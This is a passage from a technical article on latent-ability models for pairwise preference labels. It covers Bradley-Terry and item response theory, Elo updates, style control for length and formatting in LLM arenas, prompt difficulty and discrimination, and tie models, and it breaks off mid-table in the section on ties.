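# Latent-ability models for pairwise preference data: separating generator quality, prompt difficulty and annotator noise

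## What a preference label records and how it is usually modelled

Latent-ability models are statistical models that explain observations, such as exam answers or the results of chess games, by hidden quantities called latent variables, such as a student's ability or a player's strength. In work on large language models, the observations are preference labels. Each label is one annotator's choice between two responses to the same prompt, sometimes with a tie allowed. Developers collect many of these labels to rank language models and train new ones.

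Each preference label reflects several influences. One of the two responses may come from a much stronger model. The prompt may leave good and bad models plenty of room to differ, or almost none. The annotator may be careful, hurried, or inclined to prefer long answers. Latent-ability models are meant to estimate these influences separately, using a record of which response each annotator chose.

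### How preference data come about

To produce a preference label, an annotator compares two responses to the same prompt and picks one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. Asked who the president of South Africa was, Flan-T5-XXL, an older and weaker model, answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer, but the label does not show whether that was because of the correct name, the fuller sentence or the advice to check. Annotators weigh helpfulness, correctness, safety, politeness and clarity together, as *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) points out, and the training signal keeps only which response they preferred.

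For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a dataset of about 40,000 comparisons, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) took prompts from two collections of real chatbot conversations. They used 17 generators, the language models that write the responses, and gave each prompt to two of them. The generators included models with 2 billion parameters and far larger ones, such as Nemotron 4 with 340 billion. Three to five annotators then rated each pair of responses on a six-step scale that ran from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other, with no middle option. The team kept the three annotations that agreed most, discarded pairs on which those three still lay more than two points apart, and averaged the three for each remaining pair. Agreement in the finished dataset is high, with a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect. Wang and colleagues credit the filtering for part of that, so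 the figure is weak evidence of how well the annotators agreed before filtering.

People do not always repeat their own choices. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, had ten participants judge 75 pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They picked the same side 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. Ten people are too few for precise percentages, but the labels often changed even though the annotator, the prompt and both responses stayed the same.

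The annotator can be a language model, which researchers call a judge when it is used this way. To make large experiments affordable, *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) used a judge to score each response from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness, and counted the response with the higher average as preferred.

The public website Arena collects votes from its visitors to rank models. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. According to Arena's *How It Works*, the votes shape public leaderboards, and the company shares some of the feedback with model developers.

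Developers use preference labels to train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback. They first fine-tune a language model on good answers that people have written. They then train a second network, the reward model, on the preference labels to score any response to any prompt. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned version. Comparisons suit this purpose because, as Liu and colleagues note, people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

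Most preference datasets contain responses from generators of different strength (mixed-quality outputs). Ranking sites need these because a leaderboard has to place weak models as well as strong ones. In training data, using several generators makes the responses more varied. Samples from a single model tend to cluster around a few ways of answering (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*), and a vote between near-duplicates adds little information. Some studies deliberately use only one generator. In the memory study, the same generator wrote both responses in each pair so that they differed only in their use of stored personal information.

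### The Bradley-Terry model

The standard model for both uses is the Bradley-Terry model. It assigns a score s_i to every competitor i, and the probability of a win depends only on the difference between two scores:

P(i beats j) = σ(s_i − s_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a 50% chance of winning, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. The difference in scores equals the log-odds of a win, the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. Ernst Zermelo published the model in the late 1920s in work on chess, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. The Elo ratings of chess players use a closely related model.

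*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects about two dozen derivations of this formula. One of the simplest requires odds to multiply along a chain. If F beats G in two matches out of three (odds of 2 to 1), and G beats H equally often, then F should beat H in four matches out of five (4 to 1). Under mild conditions, only the Bradley-Terry model has this property. The formula depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. Analysts therefore fix the zero point by convention, for instance by making all scores sum to zero.

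Arena computes its rankings with this model, treating language models as the competitors. In reward modelling, the competitors are individual responses, and each appears in far fewer comparisons. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists a set of Arena data with 136,000 comparisons among 53 models, or about 5,000 per model. HH-RLHF, an early training dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, has 160,000 comparisons among 320,000 responses, so a typical response appears only once, and a single vote is not enough to estimate a separate score for it.

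The remedy is to let a neural network compute the scores. Write r(x, y) for the number that the network outputs for response y to prompt x, y_w for the response that won the vote and y_l for the one that lost. The probability of the recorded choice is then σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), and the loss for that pair is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

Training adjusts the network to minimize the sum of these losses, which is equivalent to maximizing the probability of the recorded votes. A pair adds 0.13 to the sum when the network scores the winner 2 points above the loser, 0.69 when it scores them equally, and 2.13 when it scores the loser 2 points higher. Since all pairs share one network, what it learns from one prompt also affects how it scores responses that no annotator has seen.

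The formula and its assumptions are the same in both uses. It has no term for the annotator, so it gives a specialist who spends ten minutes on a pair the same chance of picking the better response as a crowdworker who clicks at random. Liu and colleagues call this an assumption of homogeneous feedback and warn that ignoring real differences between annotators can bias the estimated rewards.

The usual model also treats all prompts alike. A score gap of 1 between two responses implies a 73% win rate whether the prompt asks for a hard proof or a birthday greeting. A reward model could partly compensate by giving the two greetings closer scores, but a small gap could then mean either that the responses differ little in quality or that the prompt barely reveals the difference.

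The Bradley-Terry model also places everything on one scale. For Arena's 53 models, it derives the win probabilities for all 1,378 possible pairings from 52 free parameters. Having so few parameters makes sparse data usable, but the single scale rules out cycles in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A. The reward-model version also assumes that all annotators share one scale. When two annotators disagree, the usual interpretation is that one of them made a noisy observation of a quality they both recognise. Halpern and colleagues object that some of these disagreements are differences in values, and that fitting one score settles them without anyone having decided how.

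### Item response theory

Test designers have faced a similar mixture for decades, because a wrong answer can mean a weak student or a hard question. Their answer is item response theory (IRT), a family of models from psychometrics, the science of psychological and educational measurement. It has served to build school tests, mental health screeners and, more recently, evaluations of language models, as Lalor, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Item Response Theory for Natural Language Processing*, recount. A common version is the two-parameter logistic model:

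P(i answers item j correctly) = σ(a_j (s_i − b_j)).

Here s_i is the test-taker's ability, which textbooks usually write as θ, but s matches the notation for the Bradley-Terry scores. The difficulty b_j is the ability at which the chance of success is 50%, and the discrimination a_j is how steeply that chance rises around this point. If a test-taker's ability is one point above an item's difficulty, the chance of success is 88% with a discrimination of 2 and 73% with a discrimination of 1. With a discrimination of 0.25 it is 56%, so the extra ability helps very little.

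Items do seem to differ greatly in discrimination. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted the model to eight safety benchmarks, with 192 language models as the test-takers. The fitted discriminations varied about tenfold within each benchmark, and on all eight, statistical tests rejected the hypothesis that every item has the same discrimination. Part of such a spread can be estimation noise. When the team split the language models into two halves and fitted each half without extra constraints, the 25 items on one benchmark with the highest discriminations in the first half kept only 28% of their discrimination in the second. Mild prior assumptions about the parameters raised that to 68%, so some of the variation is real, but it is easy to overstate.

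Low discrimination can also have causes outside the question. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, found that many of the low-discrimination items in their benchmarks had a wrong answer key, so strong models lost points for correct answers. Both studies concern items with a scored answer, so they make it plausible, but do not show, that prompts in preference data differ in the same way.

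When every discrimination parameter equals 1, the two-parameter model becomes the Rasch model, σ(s_i − b_j), which is the Bradley-Terry formula with the question as the opponent. *Random pairing MLE for estimation of item parameters in Rasch model* (2024) describes the Rasch model as a Bradley-Terry model with two groups of players, persons and items, where matches occur only between the groups.

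Hamilton and colleagues give another route, due to the psychometrician David Andrich, that comes closer to a preference vote. Let candidates i and j attempt the same item under the Rasch model, and look only at the occasions when exactly one of them passes. The probability that i passes and j fails is e^(s_i − b) divided by a certain product. The probability of the reverse is e^(s_j − b) divided by the same product. Given that one of the two happened, the chance that i was the one to pass is therefore

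e^(s_i) / (e^(s_i) + e^(s_j)) = σ(s_i − s_j),

and the difficulty b has dropped out. The same calculation with a discrimination a left in the model gives σ(a(s_i − s_j)). This is Bradley-Terry with a slope on the gap, and the standard model fixes that slope at 1 for every prompt and every annotator.

### What a 60% win rate can mean

Suppose response A wins 60% of a large number of votes against response B. The odds are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5, and the log-odds are 0.405. The log-odds equal the slope times the quality gap d, so with a slope of 1 the gap is 0.405. A slope of 0.25 and a gap of 1.62 fit the votes equally well, even though this gap is four times as large. With a slope of 1, a gap of 1.62 would mean a win rate of 83%.

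The low slope, if there is one, could come from the prompt. A request for a one-line greeting leaves a much better writer little room to show the difference. The low slope could also come from the annotators, who may have been tired or lacked the knowledge to judge the responses. The slope may also vary between annotators. If three in ten judge a gap of 1.62 with slope 1 and the other seven choose at random, the overall win rate is again 60%. Ten thousand votes would fix the win rate to within about one percentage point but would not distinguish between these explanations. A reward model that fits these votes exactly gives A and B scores 0.405 apart in every case.

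Something like this happened in HelpSteer3-Preference, where votes on general, scientific and coding prompts clustered around a clear preference for one side or the other, while votes on multilingual prompts clustered near the middle. Wang and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. One contractor supplied the annotators for the first three groups and another supplied those for the multilingual prompts, so the first may have trained its annotators to express stronger preferences. Alternatively, the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so that the generators' answers differed less. The coding prompts came from the same source as the multilingual ones and still drew strong preferences. This slightly favours the contractor explanation but is not conclusive, because each group of prompts had annotators from only one contractor.

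Two practical questions depend on telling such cases apart. One concerns calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated reward model gives responses a 70% chance of being preferred, annotators prefer them 70% of the time. If careless annotators produced the 60%, a careful annotator would choose A about 83% of the time, and a reward model that has learned 60% would underestimate that probability. One can test whether separate terms for prompts and annotators bring a reward model's probabilities closer to the truth.

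A developer with a fixed budget must also decide which comparisons to buy. If votes on a pair are split because the prompt draws responses of similar quality from both generators, more votes on that pair are mostly a waste of money, and a different prompt would reveal more about the generators. If the votes are split because the annotators are noisy, it may be well worth showing the same pair to someone else. Before paying for the next vote, the developer can only estimate which explanation holds from the votes already collected.

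## Generator quality: ratings, covariates and variation between responses

Arenas give each generator one rating for its strength. The rating is an average over many prompts and responses, and the votes behind it also reflect features such as response length, which may or may not be related to strength.

### Elo updates and maximum-likelihood fits

Arpad Elo devised his rating system for chess. Before a game between i and j, the current scores imply a probability p = σ(s_i − s_j) that i wins. Afterwards, with y = 1 if i won and y = 0 if i lost, both scores move by the same amount in opposite directions:

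s_i ← s_i + K(y − p)

s_j ← s_j − K(y − p)

The constant K scales the step. A favourite gains little from winning because p was already close to 1, while an underdog gains a lot.

The same rule follows from the Bradley-Terry model. The log-probability of a single result is

ℓ = y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p).

The derivative of log σ(z) is 1 − σ(z), and the derivative of log(1 − σ(z)) is −σ(z). The derivative of ℓ with respect to s_i is therefore y(1 − p) − (1 − y)p = y − p, and with respect to s_j it is −(y − p). So each Elo update is a gradient ascent step on the log-likelihood of the latest result, with K as the learning rate. *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (Olesker-Taylor, 2024) describes Elo as stochastic gradient descent with a fixed step size. *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians* (Szczecinski, 2026) shows that Elo's rule is exactly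 a gradient step only if the win probability is a logistic function. Elo himself used the cumulative normal curve, for which his rule is only approximately a gradient step.

Each step starts where the previous one ended, so the order of the results affects the final ratings. Chess ratings use a scale on which 400 points multiply the odds by ten, so a gap of 1 in the formula above is about 174 points. Suppose models A and B both start at 1000, K is 32, and each wins one game. If A wins first, it rises to 1016 and B falls to 984. A is now a slight favourite, so losing the second game lowers its rating by 17.5 points, and the two finish at 998.5 and 1001.5. If B had won first, A would have finished ahead. A maximum-likelihood fit instead finds the scores that make the whole record most probable. The log-probability of the record is a sum over games, so their order doesn't matter, and here the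 fit gives A and B equal scores.

Arena began with Elo but dropped it because the ratings varied considerably under the online update, according to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023). The team first reshuffled the votes 1,000 times to get stable scores, then switched to a Bradley-Terry fit. *am-ELO* (2025) starts by making the same switch. Elo's sensitivity to recent results is useful for chess players, whose skill changes, but most language models are fixed once released. A provider can still change a hosted model without notice, so LMSYS began rating versions separately. Two versions of GPT-4 that had shared one entry were rated 1201 and 1152, although LMSYS could not rule out that the site's users had changed between the two periods.

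### Adding length, formatting and position

A covariate enters the model as an extra term in the log-odds:

log-odds(A beats B) = s_A − s_B + γ_1 x_1 + γ_2 x_2 + …

Each x is the difference in a measured feature between the two responses, and γ is the change in log-odds per unit of that difference. For position, x equals 1 in every comparison, and γ is the advantage of the response on the left. *Modelling Competitive Sports* (2017) similarly treats home advantage as a constant added to the log-odds.

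Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added such terms to Arena's leaderboard and called the method style control. The four features were the answer's length in tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) and its numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. For each feature f, they divided the difference between the two answers by their total, (f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B). A 20-token difference therefore gives 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500. Length was the dominant style factor. With style control, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose.

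The scores s absorb the effect of any stable trait of a generator, such as a habit of writing long answers. The length coefficient γ is therefore estimated from variation within pairings, by comparing A's win rate against B in battles where A's answer is much longer with its win rate in battles where it is not. The adjustment then applies γ to the habitual difference in length too. If A's answers are typically one standard deviation longer than B's and γ is 0.25 per standard deviation, style control attributes 0.25 log-odds units of A's lead to length, or 43 points on the 400-point scale.

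Arena has kept revising its covariates. In August 2025 it returned its leaderboard for search-based answers to plain Bradley-Terry ratings because style affected votes differently there. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, votes from a new kind of battle, started in the middle of an ordinary chat, favoured the model on the left and models from the same organisation as the model that wrote the earlier turns. Arena added a term for each effect in May 2026. Scale AI's rival arena also controls for loading time, according to its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*.

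The coefficients depend on who votes. *Polyrating* (Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, 2024) fitted the same covariates to votes by people and by a language-model judge. The typical difference in length between two answers was worth 41 rating points with people and 48 with the judge. Position was worth 3 points with people and 38 with the judge. Text that was easier to read gained about 11 points with people and lost about 4 with the judge. A point on *Polyrating*'s scale is smaller than on the usual Elo scale, because 400 points multiply the odds by about 2.7 rather than ten. A 41-point advantage therefore raises an even chance of winning to 52.6%.

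Polyrating also gives each generator a base rating plus an adjustment for each type of task, such as coding or mathematics, to compare its ratings across tasks. Votes alone cannot support that comparison because every vote is between two responses to the same prompt, so raising all the coding ratings by 40 points would not change any prediction. Dekoninck and colleagues therefore add a prior assumption that task adjustments are close to zero, and the comparison across tasks depends on it.

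### What recent arenas estimate

In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents each train the same base model into a chatbot, and asked people to vote between the chatbots. In a second stage, the agents retrained their chatbots using those votes, and people voted again. The style coefficients below come from 795 votes in the first stage and 1,096 in the second, with 95% intervals in brackets. All coefficients, including Arena's, are in log-odds per standard deviation of the relative difference.

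| Feature | Arena, 2024 | RSI Arena, stage 1 | RSI Arena, stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 (−0.036 to 0.370) | 0.394 (0.242 to 0.559) |
| List items | 0.031 | 0.294 (0.118 to 0.485) | 0.222 (0.065 to 0.366) |
| Headers | 0.024 | −0.007 (−0.190 to 0.174) | 0.117 (−0.016 to 0.252) |
| Bold passages | 0.019 | 0.223 (0.030 to 0.445) | −0.007 (−0.162 to 0.164) |

The estimated effect of bold text vanished between the stages, and that of length more than doubled. Voters' tastes probably did not change that much in two weeks. The samples are small, and long answers tend to contain more lists and bold text, which makes it hard to separate the effects of length, lists and bold text.

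The combined adjustment still made a large difference. In the first stage, the longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. The reference model, NVIDIA's chatbot version of the base model, led the best agent-trained model by 1,182 to 1,161 without style control. With style control, the two were nearly level, at 1,094 and 1,095, and the gap between the best and worst of the ten agent-trained models shrank from 365 points to 208.

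Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government, has far more data. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 decisive votes on 116 models. They report the change in the odds of winning per standard deviation of the raw difference in a feature between two answers, so their figures are not comparable with those in the table. Bold text was associated with 27% higher odds when it was the only style feature in the statistical model, 19% when the other formatting features were added, and 11% when length and language were also included. In that full model, length was associated with 8% higher odds, and varied vocabulary, measured in a way that hardly depends on length, with 17%. Position made no difference, as the model shown first won 49.9% of the votes.

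A single coefficient can also hide opposite effects on different kinds of request. Fences around code had almost no effect overall, but they were associated with 13% higher odds of winning on coding requests and 6% lower odds on writing requests. These figures are rough because Zilinskas and colleagues sorted the requests with simple keyword rules, but they suggest that voters reward formatting where it fits the task.

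Adjusting for formatting alone moved mistral-large-2512 from 3rd place to 24th. The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by ten places or more, with GPT-5.3 rising 43 places and gpt-oss-120b falling 48. Yet the raw and fully adjusted ratings had a correlation of 0.93. When many models have nearly equal ratings, a small change in rating can move a model many places. Rankings are fragile even without covariates. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that removing a very small, deliberately chosen fraction of the votes could reorder the top models.

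*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an arena for questions about scientific literature that reduces style differences before anyone votes. It instructs the models to write plain text and has another model standardise the format. The first voters were 102 researchers. The length coefficient was 0.141, compared with the 0.25 to 0.33 that three general-purpose arenas had reported. Zhao and colleagues conclude that their votes show less length bias and are more reliable. The smaller coefficient is evidence of reliability only if the length effect in the other arenas was a bias.

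### Bias or quality

Longer answers may win because voters mistake length for quality, or because they are more complete. Suppose that A's answers are one standard deviation longer than B's and that γ is 0.25. Style control then removes 43 points from A's rating relative to B's, which is correct if the extra text is padding but removes real quality if it consists of worked steps that users need. The votes, and therefore every estimate in the regression, could be identical in the two cases. Li and colleagues acknowledge the problem and give the example of step-by-step reasoning, which makes an answer both longer and better.

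Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with seven capability benchmarks, which do not depend on votes. If formatting were mostly a distraction, adjusting for it should make the ranking agree better with the benchmarks, but the adjusted ranking agreed slightly worse on all seven. On the broadest of them, the Epoch Capabilities Index, the rank correlation was 0.717 for the raw ranking, 0.703 after adjusting for formatting and 0.635 after the full adjustment. Each comparison covers only 10 to 38 models, and the 95% interval for the difference between the raw and formatting-adjusted rankings includes zero on every benchmark, though barely on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. The results neither support nor refute the idea that adjusted ratings are closer to true ability.

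Length seems to matter most when answers are short, which is what we would expect if longer answers are preferred for being more complete. In Compar:IA, an extra standard deviation of length was associated with 45% higher odds of being preferred among shorter answers, but only 6% among longer ones. In RSI Arena, one agent's chatbot went from a median answer of 61 tokens in the first stage to 508 in the second, and its style-controlled rating rose from 207 points below the NVIDIA reference to 35 below. If length were purely a bias and the style control removed it correctly, longer answers alone would not have raised that rating. However, the agent had also retrained the model on user feedback, so the content may have improved for other reasons. Another chatbot cut its median answer from 519 tokens to 305 and stayed at the top of the ranking.

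A more informative covariate can partly separate an answer's substance from its appearance. In SciArena, the number of citations barely mattered, with a coefficient of 0.039. Zhao and colleagues used a language model to check whether each citation supported its claim. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.155, and irrelevant or contradicting ones had −0.154. In Search Arena, a similar site for the general public, both kinds helped about equally, with coefficients of 0.29 and 0.27. The public voters apparently rewarded citations whether or not they supported the claims, unlike the researchers who voted in SciArena.

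Only an experiment that changes the presentation while keeping the content fixed can settle the question for length and formatting. Wu and Aji took a step toward this in *Style Over Substance*. They had a model write answers with deliberate flaws and found a worrying bias in how evaluators rated answers with factual errors. Until arenas run such experiments on their own voters, a style-controlled rating is best read as a prediction of how people would vote between answers that match on the measured features. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing it beside the raw rating, which seems right.

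### From a generator's average to a single response

Even a perfect rating describes only a generator's average. The quality q of one response from generator g to prompt x has three parts:

q = m_g + f_gx + e

Here m_g is the generator's mean quality over all prompts. The term f_gx is its fit to this prompt, which is positive on coding prompts for a generator that is unusually good at code. The residual e is the random variation between the generator's responses to the same prompt. A leaderboard should rank generators by m_g, whereas a reward model has to score q. Separating f_gx from e requires several responses by the same generator to the same prompt, because those share f_gx and differ in e. A dataset with one response per generator and prompt shows only the sum of f_gx and e.

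Suppose that generator A's mean is 1 above generator B's, and that annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with a slope of 1 on the quality gap. If every response had exactly its generator's mean quality, A would win σ(1) = 73.1% of the votes. Now let each response deviate from its generator's mean by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 1. The quality gap in a given comparison is then 1 plus the difference between two such deviations, which has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. A's overall win rate is the average of σ over all these gaps:

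P(A wins) = E[σ(1 + √2 Z)] ≈ 0.68, where Z is a standard normal variable.

The rate falls because the logistic curve flattens towards the top. If random variation between responses adds 1.41 to A's advantage, A's chance of winning rises from 73% to 92%, but if it subtracts 1.41, the chance drops to 40%, a much larger change.

A model with one score per generator estimates a gap of about 0.73 from this win rate, instead of 1. Annotators with a slope of 0.73 and uniform responses would produce the same win rate. Variation between responses therefore looks like noisy annotation, even though the annotators in this example judged every pair as well as the model allows.

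Repeated votes on the same two responses can distinguish variation between responses from annotator noise. Two annotators who see the same pair will agree about 68% of the time if the responses vary as described, because both are judging the same draw, but only 56% of the time if the annotators are noisy and the responses uniform. This check is impossible in an arena where each pair of responses gets a single vote.

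This shrinkage often does little damage to a leaderboard. In the same setting, a true gap of 2 shrinks to about 1.49, nearly the same proportion, so the generators stay in the correct order as long as they all vary equally. If one generator varies more than the others, its win rate moves towards 50% against every opponent, which makes it look better against stronger models and worse against weaker ones.

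A related problem is that Elo scores are noisy estimates. Szczecinski shows that the scale that suits updating them is therefore wrong for predicting results, and derives a correction. In six years of FIFA's ranking of men's national football teams, the correction substantially improved predictions, and most teams' ratings had not yet converged.

### Ranking without the logistic form

So far the votes have followed the logistic formula, given the right quality gap, but real preferences may not. When they don't, the ranking depends on which matches the arena schedules. Suppose that A beats B in 70% of votes, B beats C in 70%, and C beats A in 60%. With equal numbers of votes on each pairing, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks A first, B second and C third. If the arena collects hardly any votes between A and B, the other two pairings place B above C and C above A, so A drops from first to last even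 though no voter's preference has changed.

*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by choosing the ranking score first and leaving the win probabilities unconstrained. One possible score is the Borda score, a model's average win rate against all the others. In the example it is 55% for A, 50% for B and 45% for C, however many votes each pairing received. Another is rank centrality, the share of time a rater would spend on each model in the long run if they kept switching between models according to the preference probabilities. The paper's method, DMLRank, computes the score for each prompt and then averages over prompts, so a model's strength can vary from prompt to prompt.

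An analyst can estimate the probabilities by training any machine-learning model on the votes or by using a language-model judge. If these estimates were used directly, their errors would carry over into the score. DMLRank adds a correction term that offsets these errors, which keeps the confidence intervals valid in large samples. With a Bradley-Terry fit whose formula is wrong, more votes narrow the intervals around a biased value. One version of the new score equals the usual Bradley-Terry score when the formula is right.

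This freedom requires every pairing to have some chance of being drawn on every kind of prompt. If A and B never meet, the Borda score in the example cannot be estimated. Each pairing also needs its own evidence, from votes or a good judge, because no formula links the pairings. The analyst must also choose which score to use, since Borda and rank centrality can put the same models in a different order. A Borda score rises when an arena adds weak opponents, whereas a Bradley-Terry gap would not if the formula held. Frauen and colleagues point to the familiar result from voting theory that no ranking method is best on every criterion.

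## Prompt difficulty: what cancels in a comparison and what remains

The formula that splits a response's quality into the generator's mean, its fit to the prompt and random variation has no term for the difficulty of the prompt. Adding one is easy. Let b_x be the amount by which prompt x lowers the quality of every response to it:

q = m_g − b_x + f_gx + e

When an annotator compares responses from generators A and B to the same prompt, the quality gap is

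d = q_A − q_B = (m_A − m_B) + (f_Ax − f_Bx) + (e_A − e_B)

The difficulty b_x lowers the quality of both responses equally, so it cancels out of the difference, as it did in Andrich's derivation of the Bradley-Terry model. If responses A and B have qualities 3 and 2 on an easy prompt and −1 and −2 on a hard one, the gap is 1 on both prompts, and the Bradley-Terry model gives A a 73% chance of winning each comparison. More votes do not help estimate b_x, because every value of b_x gives the same probability to any set of votes. Item response theory can estimate difficulty because a test compares each answer with a fixed standard of correctness, whereas a preference vote compares a response only with another response to the same prompt.

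For the same reason, Polyrating needed a prior assumption to compare ratings across tasks. The cancellation also holds when difficulty depends on known features of the prompt, such as its length. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai, 2026) models each generator's score as a constant plus a weighted sum of such features. It fixes the zero point by requiring the constants, and the weights on each feature, to sum to zero across generators.

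Reward models have the same limitation. If both responses in every pair answer the same prompt, adding any function c(x) of the prompt to the reward r(x, y) leaves the training loss unchanged. A reward model that scores a birthday greeting 3 and a proof 1 therefore gives no evidence that the greeting is the better answer. The votes don't constrain the difference between prompts, which comes from the network's architecture and training history.

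All this assumes that a hard prompt lowers both responses equally, but it will often lower the weaker generator's response more. If A's response falls from 3 to 1 while B's falls from 2 to −1, the gap grows from 1 to 2 and A's chance of winning rises from 73% to 88%. The votes reflect the wider gap, but they would look the same if A's response had risen by one point and B's had not changed.

### How steeply votes respond to quality

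A prompt can also change how much a given gap between generators matters, through the slope that item response theory calls discrimination. With a separate slope a_x for each prompt, the model is

P(A beats B on prompt x) = σ(a_x (s_A − s_B))

With a slope of 0.25 instead of 1, a generator two points ahead wins 62% of the votes instead of 88%. A positive slope scales all the gaps by the same factor, so the generators stay in the same order.

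A prompt can have low discrimination because it is very easy or because it is very hard. Nearly every generator writes a one-line greeting well, while a research problem may be so hard that every generator fails in an equally plausible way. Both prompts would have a slope near zero, and votes alone could not show which was the hard one.

Estimating the slope of a single prompt takes many votes. Even if the generators' scores were known exactly, 20 votes between two generators one point apart would estimate a slope of 1 with a standard error of about 0.5, which is too imprecise to rule out a slope of 0.25. A typical arena prompt gets one vote, so any estimate has to use information from similar prompts or from cheaper raters.

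*Rich Insights from Cheap Signals* (Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues, 2026) uses ratings from cheaper raters. In its model, the quality of a generator's response to a prompt, as one rater sees it, is a sum over a few hidden skills of the generator's proficiency in the skill, times the prompt's demand for it, times the rater's sensitivity to it. With only one skill, the log-odds of a vote are the prompt's demand times the rater's sensitivity times the gap in proficiency between the generators, so one rater's votes determine only the product of demand and sensitivity. With several skills, different prompts can favour different generators.

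In the first stage of fitting, language-model judges rate many responses, which gives estimates for the generators and prompts. In the second, the team holds these estimates fixed and uses a small set of human labels to estimate only how people weigh the skills and where they draw the line between adjacent answer categories. On benchmarks for text and image generation, as little as 10% of the human annotations was enough to recover rankings by category and to find significant differences between generators on individual prompts. However, if people care about a property of the responses that no judge's ratings reflect, the first stage will not have a skill for it.

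### Ties

Many arenas let voters declare a tie. A simple way to use these votes is to count each as half a win for both sides. P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper proposed a proper tie model in 1967. It adds a threshold η, zero or greater, which the perceived advantage must exceed before the annotator names a winner:

P(A wins) = σ(d − η)

P(B wins) = σ(−d − η)

P(tie) = 1 − σ(d − η) − σ(−d − η)

With η = 0.4, two equally good responses tie 20% of the time. The rate falls to 16% at a quality gap of 1 and to 8% at a gap of 2. With η = 0 there are no ties, and the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. In this model, a tie is evidence that the two responses are close in quality.

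Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, fitted the model to 1.37 million Arena votes on 129 generators, of which about 20% were ties. With a single threshold for all pairs, errors on tie outcomes exceeded 10%. They therefore gave each pair of generators its own threshold. Estimating thousands of these separately would invite overfitting, so they built each threshold as a sum of contributions from the two generators:

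η_ij = g_i · φ_j + g_j · φ_i

The vectors φ are fixed in advance, and the vectors g, with up to 20 numbers per generator, are estimated from the votes. Ameli and colleagues report that this reduced the error in fitting ties by two orders of magnitude.

The gain looks much smaller for individual votes, where the average log loss fell from 1.0095 to 1.0050. Over the whole dataset, that adds up to about 6,200 units of log-likelihood for some 2,600 extra parameters, well above the roughly 1,300 units that fitting noise would produce. Pairs of generators seem to differ in how often they tie, but knowing this hardly helps to predict the next vote. The thresholds also ignore the prompt, so the model gives the same two generators the same chance of a tie on a greeting as on a proof.

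Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, suspected that the prompt matters more than the pair. They used three sets of real arena votes: 106,000 on text models, 24,000 on search agents and 30,000 on models that accept images. Between 30% and 40% of the votes in each set were draws (ties). They ran four rating systems (Elo, Glicko-2, TrueSkill and an online version of Bradley-Terry) through the votes in order, predicting each result from the current ratings before updating them. They then repeated this without updating the ratings after draws, but still counted draws when measuring accuracy.

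Skipping those updates improved prediction accuracy by a relative average of 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for Bradley-Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so the gain did not come from using less data. The absolute gain is small. On the search data, the accuracy of Bradley-Terry rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. TrueSkill, the only one of the four with a built-in margin for draws, gained the least, so part of the problem may lie in how the other systems handle draws.

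To find out where draws come from, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the queries in 3,000 of the text battles from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Draws were more common on queries graded 0 for difficulty (risk ratio 1.37, where 1 means no association) and on queries graded 0 for subjectivity (1.35). Most other grades showed no clear association, although the most subjective queries produced fewer draws. The difficulty grades are a language model's estimates. Many queries, such as a request for a capital city, are probably both very easy and very objective, so the two ratios may partly reflect the same queries.

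A pass/fail example helps explain the result. Suppose two generators of ability 0 attempt a task under the Rasch model, and the voter declares a tie whenever both succeed or both fail.

| Difficulty of the task | Both succeed | Exactly one succeeds | Both fail |
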